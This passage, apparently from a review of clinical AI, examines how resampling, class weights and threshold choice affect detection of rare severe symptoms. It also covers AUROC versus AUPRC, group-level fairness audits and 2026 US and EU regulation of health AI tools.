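The most favourable results come from Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients, about 10% of whom were readmitted. A method similar to SMOTE raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.82 to 0.96 and its sensitivity from 8% to 91%. The resampled models overestimated risk, but the team argues that they could still be useful to a hospital that only needs to sort patients into low and high risk.

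These gains are probably too large. After undersampling, logistic regression had a sensitivity of 66%, a positive predictive value of 70% and an AUROC of 0.77. If only 10% of the test patients had returned to hospital, these figures would imply false alarms for only about 3% of the others. That would require an AUROC of about 0.95, assuming the model's scores were normally distributed in each group. The reported figures fit a test set in which half of the patients had returned. Some of the testing therefore seems to have used resampled data, which makes positive predictive value look much higher than it would be on a ward. With SMOTE, testing on resampled data can also place an invented patient in the test set and the real patients used to create it in the training set.

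The argument about low and high risk does not depend on these figures. If a system shows the nurse only "severe" or "not severe", nobody sees the inflated risk, and a resampled model with a 50% threshold can work well. But a model trained on the original data can show the same two labels, and its threshold is easier to change if the clinic has fewer nurses or decides that misses do more harm than it had thought.

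Resampling could improve ranking in models with safeguards against flukes. In the earlier example of a decision tree, a minimum leaf size hid the high risk of 10 patients with a rare combination of drug and tumour, 9 of whom had severe pain. If the team includes each severe patient's record 19 times, the 9 patients become 171 records, and the tree can give the combination its own leaf. After the odds correction, the predicted risk is 90%, which matches the observed 9 in 10. But three severe patients who share a combination by coincidence also become 57 records, so the tree will treat the coincidence as a pattern. Which effect is larger depends on the data and the algorithm, which may partly explain why resampling helped some algorithms and harmed others in the simulations by Carriero and colleagues.

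Class weights are easier to justify when they reflect the harm of errors. If a clinic decides that missing severe pain is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the team can count severe patients 9 times in training instead of 19. A 50% threshold then has the same effect as a 10% threshold on the original risks. With a flexible model and plenty of data, weighting and threshold shifting should flag nearly the same patients. A simple model cannot fit every patient well, and weighting makes it fit best near the risk at which the clinic's decision changes. Van den Goorbergh's team did not simulate class weights, so their results are not evidence against this use.

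### From yes/no outcomes to a 0 to 10 scale

All of these studies predicted two-category outcomes, while Bhati and colleagues balanced eleven pain scores. The inflation works the same way with more categories. Suppose 80% of a clinic's scores are low, 15% are moderate and 5% are severe, and one patient's true chances of the three levels are 60%, 28% and 12%.

| | Low | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
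| Share of the clinic's scores | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| The patient's true chances | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Chances after balancing the levels | 15% | 37% | 48% |

Balancing divides each level's chance by how common that level is, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A model trained on the balanced data would label this patient "severe", although the true chance of that level is 12%. Multiplying each result by that level's share at the clinic and rescaling again recovers the true chances.

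With eleven levels, the distortion can be larger. About 44% of the pain scores in the 2023 study were 0, and if 1% were 10, balancing would have multiplied the odds of a 10 compared with a 0 by 44. This may be one reason why the model was less accurate than the patient's last score for people with little pain, although the study did not include a version without SMOTE.

Balancing also does not account for the order of the scores. SMOTE treats each score as a separate class and creates synthetic 10s only from real 10s. Patients who report a 10 often resemble those who report an 8 or a 5, so many of the synthetic 10s will also resemble real patients with lower scores.

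Threshold shifting adapts more easily to the scale. A model can give a probability for each of the eleven scores, and the clinic can add up the probabilities for scores 7 to 10. In the earlier example, the patient's most likely score was 0, but their chance of severe pain was 30%, so a 20% threshold would flag them.

If the clinic wants one predicted score, the team can penalize underestimates more in training. When each point of underestimation is three times as bad as a point of overestimation, the best prediction is the score the patient has a 75% chance of being at or below. For the same patient, that score is 7, while the median is 3. No study described here has compared these options with SMOTE on symptom scores, so the case for them is based on the mathematics and the results for yes/no outcomes.

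### Choosing the threshold

*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (2026) shows how much the threshold matters. The study used records of 17,018 patients with COVID-19 from 41 Brazilian hospitals to predict who would need dialysis. The model had an AUROC of about 0.93. Of every 1,000 patients, 95 needed dialysis, and the threshold determined how many of them the model found:

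| Threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Found, of 95 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 54% | 35 | 31 |
| 20% | 70% | 45% | 67 | 81 |
| 10% | 84% | 40% | 80 | 119 |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's rates. A hospital without dialysis equipment, which has to transfer patients early, might prefer the 10% threshold.

The researchers conclude that a high AUROC can hide poor detection of the rare outcome. This is true at the 50% threshold, but the same model detected most cases at a 10% threshold, so it had learned to recognise them. Training it on more patients barely improved its performance, which suggests that dataset size was not the main limit.

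The team also tried 12 resampling methods. These generally raised sensitivity and lowered positive predictive value. The AUROC usually changed little, but one method reduced it from 0.945 to 0.809 for predicting deaths. The original model's sensitivity for deaths was about 23 percentage points lower than its specificity, and the best result the researchers highlight cut this gap to 4 points. They used a 50% threshold throughout this comparison. They also reported that with a 20% threshold, the original model had a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 89.6%, a gap of less than 2 points.

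A lower threshold works as intended only if the predicted risks are accurate. The dialysis model was overconfident, so a hospital would need to recalibrate it before treating a predicted risk of 10% as a true risk of 10%.

### AUROC or AUPRC?

Researchers also have to choose a score for comparing models before anyone has set a threshold. Many prefer the AUPRC for rare outcomes because the AUROC can be high even when most alarms are wrong. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of more than 1.5 million papers that found 424 recommending the AUPRC for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

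The two scores differ in how they count false alarms. The AUROC can be calculated by setting the threshold at each severe patient's predicted risk, finding the share of non-severe patients above it, averaging these shares and subtracting the result from 1. For the AUPRC, each share is divided by the proportion of all patients above the threshold before averaging. That proportion is small at the highest predicted risks, so false alarms there count for more.

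Suppose a model ranks 100 patients by risk, and the only two severe patients are in 2nd and 50th place. The AUROC is 0.75 and the AUPRC is 0.27. Moving either severe patient up one place raises the AUROC by 0.005. Moving the patient in 2nd place to the top raises the AUPRC to 0.52, while moving the one in 50th place to 49th leaves it at 0.27. McDermott and colleagues proved that, in general, swapping two adjacent patients who are in the wrong order always adds the same amount to the AUROC, but adds more to the AUPRC when the pair is higher in the ranking.

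This can favour one group of patients over another. If severe pain is rarer in group B than in group A, a calibrated model gives most patients in B low risks, so they are near the bottom of the list. Their theorem considers the single correction that would raise the AUPRC most. As severe pain in B becomes rarer, the probability that this correction involves only patients in A approaches 100%. A team that picks models by AUPRC may therefore neglect B by choosing a model that works better for A. The theorem assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for B. It also covers only the limit where severe pain in B is extremely rare, so it does not give the size of the effect at realistic base rates.

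In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other had the outcome. Both groups had the same number of patients, and the model started with an AUROC of about 0.85. The researchers then improved the ranking of patients step by step, each time choosing the change that raised either the AUROC or the AUPRC most. Using the AUROC improved both groups about equally, while using the AUPRC improved the 5% group much more. In a more realistic version, where each step shuffled the ranking slightly and could make parts of it worse, using the AUPRC lowered the 1% group's AUROC. That version had only 100 patients per group, so the 1% group had about one patient with the outcome, and its results depended heavily on where that patient ranked.

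The researchers trained XGBoost models on four public datasets of real data and compared groups by sex and race. When the groups had similar base rates, the AUPRC did not consistently favour either one. When base rates differed more, it tended to favour the group with the higher rate, and more so as the difference grew (a rank correlation of 0.905 over eight comparisons). None of the datasets had a ratio between the groups' base rates near the simulation's 5 to 1.

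McDermott and colleagues treat this preference as a fairness problem, but who benefits depends on who has more severe symptoms. Choosing a pain model by AUPRC might favour women from Ontario's most deprived areas, who had higher odds of severe pain, though the effect would probably be small because the base rates differ by a factor of less than two. For anxiety, immigrants had lower odds of a severe score, so the same choice could work against them. The preference also depends on the recorded base rate, which may differ from the true one. If poor patients in severe pain often skip the questionnaire, severe pain may appear less common in their group than it is, and AUPRC could favour the richer group.

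McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUROC when missed cases are the main concern or when several groups must share limited help, and the AUPRC when false alarms are a serious concern and fairness between groups is not at issue. A symptom clinic fits neither case exactly, because missed pain is harmful but nurses can make only a limited number of calls. If a clinic knows how many patients its nurses can phone, sensitivity and positive predictive value at that number of calls are more informative than either score, and the clinic can calculate both separately for each group.

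## What would make symptom-based care less unequal?

Resampling the training data or lowering the threshold changes how many severe cases a model flags overall. Neither shows whether the model misses more of them in one social group than in another. A clinic that wants to narrow such a gap can audit the model group by group, train it to perform well for a small group, or set separate thresholds. It can also ask patients about their symptoms more often, or divide its nurses' time according to need. All of these have drawbacks, and some can widen the gap.

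### Auditing a model group by group

Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, recommend that health systems, software vendors and researchers routinely compare outcomes between advantaged groups and historically marginalised ones, such as racial minorities and people with lower incomes. They wrote for an expert panel convened by two US health agencies. An evidence review for the panel found large gaps in the research, so the recommendation is based mostly on expert judgement and public comments, not on studies showing that these comparisons improve care.

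An audit of a symptom model would list, for each group, the number of severe cases, the sensitivity, the positive predictive value, and the average predicted risk next to the observed rate. It should also count the severe cases the model missed, because groups with equal sensitivity can have very different numbers of missed patients. Scores of 10 should have their own row because the errors of Bhati and colleagues' model jumped at that score.

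Small groups contribute few severe cases. If a group has 200 patients and 5% of them report severe pain, the audit has 10 severe cases. If the model caught 3 of them, its observed sensitivity is 30%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 11% to 60%. The table shows how slowly this uncertainty shrinks as the number of severe cases grows.

| Patients in the group | Severe cases at 5% | 95% interval around an observed sensitivity of 30% |
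|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 19% to 44% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 24% to 37% |

Comparing two groups takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 30% and 45%, an audit needs about 160 severe cases per group, or 3,200 patients per group at a base rate of 5%. Calibration is also hard to check. If the model predicts an average risk of 5% and 10 of the 200 patients turn out to be severe cases, the prediction matches the observed rate, but the group's true rate could be as high as 9%.

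Counting surveys instead of patients makes the sample look larger than it is. Suppose 10 patients each send in four severe scores. If the model misses one of a patient's scores, it will probably miss the others too. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same patient, the 40 scores carry about as much information as 16 scores from different people.

An audit of many small groups will also find gaps that are due only to chance. If a model's true sensitivity is 30% in each of eight groups, and each group has 10 severe cases, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will differ by about 40 percentage points on average. Pooling data from several years or hospitals makes the groups larger, but it can hide a hospital where the model works badly.

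Even a large audit will miss severe cases that were never recorded. A clinic can estimate how many there are by phoning a random sample of the patients who did not respond.

### Training for a small group and a rare outcome together

Ordinary resampling copies or generates severe cases from the whole population, so most of the new cases resemble the largest group. In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*, Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) instead copied only the rare cases from one small group at a time. They tested this on two US datasets, one of intensive-care stays and one of cancer patients.

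The training data for predicting deaths in hospital came from 14,681 intensive-care stays. White patients made up 70.6% of the data and Black patients 9.6%, and 13.5% of all patients died. If Black patients died at the average rate, the data contained about 190 deaths of Black patients. To build a model for them, the team took these steps:

1. They made 19 enlarged versions of the training data, each with one more copy of every Black patient who died.
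2. They trained a neural network on the original data and on each enlarged version, which gave 20 candidate models.
3. They adjusted the predicted risks using separate patients whose data they had not enlarged, and chose a threshold from the results for all races together.
4. From the three models with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity, they picked the one with the highest AUPRC for Black patients.

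They then used that model only for Black patients and repeated the procedure for other groups. Adding 19 copies of each of the 190 deaths produces about 3,800 records, roughly twice the number of deaths among all other patients. These records still describe only 190 people, so the copying adds no information about how Black patients' illnesses differ.

The method raised sensitivity for underrepresented groups by up to 38.0%, although this is the best result among several groups and tasks. Afrose and colleagues also measured disparity by dividing the highest sensitivity of any race or age group by the lowest, so sensitivities of 60% and 40% give a ratio of 1.5. For hospital deaths and five-year breast cancer survival, the method improved this ratio by 14.8% to 23.9% compared with the uncorrected model. It also did better than eight standard resampling methods, by 5.6% to 88.0%. The ratio does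 not count false alarms, so it cannot show whether they increased along with sensitivity.

Some of the gain probably comes from higher predicted risks for patients who resemble the copied cases, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for that group. The threshold alone makes a large difference. With the same network and Boston database, Röösli and colleagues predicted 25.5% of deaths at a 50% threshold, while Afrose and colleagues predicted 60.9% with a tuned threshold, before making any corrections. The AUROC was 0.86 in both studies.

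Afrose and colleagues considered choosing a separate threshold for each group but decided against it because some groups had only a few hundred patients in the tuning data, so the thresholds might have fitted chance patterns. A clinic that used their method would also have few patients in some groups when it checked whether the new model was better. It would also need to know each patient's race and decide which model to use for patients with mixed or unrecorded race.

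The method corrects only for having too few patients from a group. The team assumed that errors in the records were equally common in every group. If poor patients in severe pain skip the questionnaire more often, copying the recorded severe cases would raise the predicted risks, but by an amount unrelated to the number of missing cases.

In August 2026, Zhang, Dunn, Naseem and Kim published a training method that does not need patients' demographic data once the model is in use. According to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), the method makes the model's certainty about a diagnosis more similar across groups defined by combinations of age, sex and race. The team tested it on 10,015 images of skin lesions and 10,000 photographs of the back of the eye.

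| Task | Gap in sensitivity before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 50 points | 26 points | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Glaucoma | 41 points | 31 points | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The gaps narrowed without any loss in overall ranking, which is evidence that fairer models need not be less accurate. But the remaining gaps are large, and groups defined by three characteristics at once can be small enough for chance to create a gap of that size. An image of a skin lesion also contains much more information about cancer than a patient's last few scores do about next month's pain. The glaucoma model, whose AUROC was close to that of the symptom models, improved less.

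### Separate thresholds and the conflict between fairness criteria

A clinic can also keep one model and use a lower threshold for the group whose severe cases the model misses more often. This can make sensitivity equal, but when the groups have different base rates, it makes another performance measure unequal.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. In a calibrated model, the average predicted risk in a group equals the group's base rate, p. Let s be the average predicted risk of the patients who turn out to have severe symptoms, and n that of the other patients in the group. Then

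p × s + (1 − p) × n = p, and therefore n = p × (1 − s) / (1 − p).

In the hypothetical clinic where 5% of patients had severe pain, s was 21% and n was 4%. If another group has a base rate of 10% and the same s, its n must be 8.8%. Patients without severe pain in this group therefore have about twice the average predicted risk of those in the first group, so they will tend to get more unnecessary calls. The two groups can have the same n only if s is 100%, which requires a perfect model.

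A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of equality it wants. Chin and colleagues call an algorithm unbiased if patients who receive the same score have the same basic needs. This is close to calibration within each group, so a model that meets their definition will usually have different error rates across groups. They also ask developers to state such trade-offs explicitly.

Equal sensitivity can involve a trade-off, as the earlier example with groups A and B shows. With one threshold for everyone, the model was more sensitive in A, and the clinic needed about 80 extra calls in B to reach the same sensitivity there. It could instead make those calls to patients in A with the same 10% risk.

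| Use of the calls | Severe cases found (A, B) | Severe cases missed (A, B) | Gap in missed cases | Correct alarms (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no extra calls | 64, 24 | 36, 26 | 10 | 40%, 40% |
| 80 extra calls in B, for equal sensitivity | 64, 32 | 36, 18 | 18 | 40%, 23% |
| 80 extra calls in A | 72, 24 | 28, 26 | 2 | 30%, 40% |

Both ways of allocating the calls find 8 additional severe cases. Equalising sensitivity widens the gap in missed cases from 10 to 18, while calling more patients in A almost closes it. If A is the poorer group, equalising sensitivity would leave it further behind, even though the rule sounds fair.

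Lowering the threshold for one group makes more sense when the model underestimates that group's risk. In the earlier example, where half of A's severe cases were recorded as not severe, the model predicted half the true risk for everyone in A. Lowering A's threshold from 25% to 12.5% would flag the same 160 patients as accurate risks would have. Doubling A's predicted risks would also flag these patients, and clinicians could then read the predictions as true risks. Either way, the clinic needs outside evidence of how many severe cases are missing from the records.

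In the United States, thresholds that differ by race also raise a legal problem. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had also covered practices with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for such effects, arguing that the old provisions encouraged hospitals to engage in "racial balancing" to avoid trouble with regulators.

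According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), HHS also deleted a provision that let hospitals give special consideration to race to reach groups they served inadequately. A hospital could have cited that provision to defend a lower threshold for Black patients.

Supporters of group-specific thresholds can argue that a single threshold leaves more of a group's pain untreated when the model underestimates that group's risk. Opponents can answer that two patients with the same predicted risk should get the same care whatever their race. The rule change makes group-specific thresholds harder to defend in practice. It also makes unintended gaps harder to challenge, because the department will now consider statistical disparities only as part of the evidence for intentional discrimination.

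Title VI does not cover income, so a threshold based on neighbourhood deprivation would not raise the same problem unless the hospital was using neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Correcting the records or phoning people who have not responded would avoid the dispute altogether, because neither requires the clinic to treat patients differently by race.

### Asking patients instead of predicting

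Clinics can often learn how patients feel by asking them. In the earlier example, two groups completed 79% and 68% of their questionnaires, and a model that needed a previous questionnaire found 24% and 20% of their severe cases. If the clinic instead acted on every severe score that patients reported, it would find 79% and 68% of severe cases, assuming patients in severe pain answered as often as others.

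| Approach | Severe cases missed per 100, group with 79% completion | Group with 68% completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from earlier questionnaires | 76 | 80 | 4 |
| Acting on reported scores | 21 | 32 | 11 |
| Reported scores, plus phone calls that reach half of the others | 10.5 | 16 | 5.5 |

Asking patients about their symptoms helps both groups far more than the prediction does, but on its own it widens the gap between them because one group answers less often. Phone calls then halve the gap. For each round of questionnaires, staff would call 210 patients per 1,000 in the first group and 320 per 1,000 in the second, which would take about 18 and 27 hours at five minutes a call.

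A questionnaire can detect severe pain only once it has begun, while a forecast might allow the clinic to prevent it. It is also uncertain how many people a phone call would reach. But there is better evidence for using reported scores than predicted ones. Patients in PRO-TECT benefited when clinics acted on the scores they reported, and no trial has shown a comparable benefit from predicted scores.

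Translated forms would help where language is the barrier, as it seems to have been for many Hispanic patients at the Florida cancer centre. They would not close the gap between Black and White patients there, because language did not explain it. Paper forms and tablets in the waiting room reach patients who do not use the online version, but a patient who answers only at the clinic cannot report pain that begins between visits until the next one.

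Asking more often also has a limit, because many patients stop answering. A clinic could instead keep the surveys short and phone patients who leave one unanswered. The REACH team tested and rejected the opposite plan, in which the system asked less often when predictions were low. Phoning also guards against wrongly assuming that patients who rarely make contact are well.

### Dividing alarms by need and checking each site

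When staff can respond to only a fixed number of alarms, the way a health system divides them among clinics affects who gets help. Suppose groups A and B attend different clinics, and the health system can pay for 220 calls in all. It could divide them in three ways:

| Division of the 220 calls | Calls (A, B) | Severe cases found (A, B) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, since the clinics are the same size | 110, 110 | 44, 29 | 73 |
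| By number of severe cases | 147, 73 | 59, 25 | 84 |
| By each patient's predicted risk | 160, 60 | 64, 24 | 88 |

Splitting the calls between the clinics in proportion to their severe cases finds nearly as many of those cases as splitting them by predicted risk. It requires a good estimate of how common severe symptoms are at each clinic, but the predicted risks do not have to be comparable between clinics. The estimate has to include patients who do not answer. If clinic A's records contained only half of its severe cases, the two clinics would appear to have equal need and would get 110 calls each.

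Dividing alarms among symptoms needs a similar judgement. In the Toronto simulation, a single threshold for all nine symptoms removed the alarms for nausea and anxiety, and equal quotas did not reflect how common each symptom was. A clinic could instead set each threshold by the harm of missing that symptom and by how much staff can do about it. If it judged a missed rise in pain to be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a missed rise in drowsiness three times as bad, the thresholds would be 10% and 25%. Nurses and patients may disagree about these ratios, but they can discuss them openly, which is harder when a quota has set them by accident.

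A model's performance can also differ between sites, as it did across Ontario's cancer centres in Yuan and colleagues' study, so each site needs monitoring. Small sites present the same sample-size problem as small groups in an audit. At a site with 200 patients and 10 severe cases a year, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.19 either way, so a year of data might not distinguish a good model from a useless one. Small sites could pool their results if their patients are similar, or watch for simpler warning signs, such as a sudden drop in the number of alarms or completed surveys.

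Records of when staff overruled a model can reveal problems sooner. In a US Medicare pilot, for example, AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These were payment decisions, not symptom forecasts, but a clinic could keep the same kind of record by noting each severe symptom that a nurse found in a patient the model had rated as low risk.

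### What the rules require in late 2026

US law still requires hospitals to look for discrimination in some of the tools they use. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule's requirements for these tools took effect in May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

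Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and then to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination (DLA Piper, 2024). HHS told health-care organisations in a letter that the duty to identify these tools is ongoing, but the rule does not prescribe particular steps.

The rule's duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, not its errors. Bhati and colleagues' model would fall under this duty in a US hospital because it used sex and age. A model that used only previous scores and cancer type might not, even if it missed far more severe pain in Black patients because their records had more gaps. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still cover such a model, but nothing would prompt the hospital to examine it. Income is not on the rule's list of inputs, so the rule does not directly address the differences the Ontario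 studies found between rich and poor areas.

A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against discrimination by race, colour, national origin, age and disability, as well as the parts on sex that the ruling did not affect. It is less clear how regulators will treat a tool that unintentionally produces unequal results, now that the department has abandoned liability for such effects under Title VI.

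Hospitals are about to lose information that could help them meet these duties. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended patients, training data, known risks and performance. In October 2026, the federal office that certifies the software finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement from 28 December. Nonalgorithmic reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools.

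The office argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety, not clinicians.

ONC's earlier proposal, in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still cuts the descriptions of AI tools.

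Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and request them again whenever the vendor updates the model. For a symptom model, hospitals could also request the sensitivity and the number of missed severe cases for each group. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small clinic with poorer patients has less bargaining power and fewer staff to check the answers.

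The European Union has adopted stricter duties but delayed them. Under its AI Act, the duties of developers of high-risk systems include examining their training data for bias. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval, so it would probably apply to a symptom alarm that counts as a medical device.
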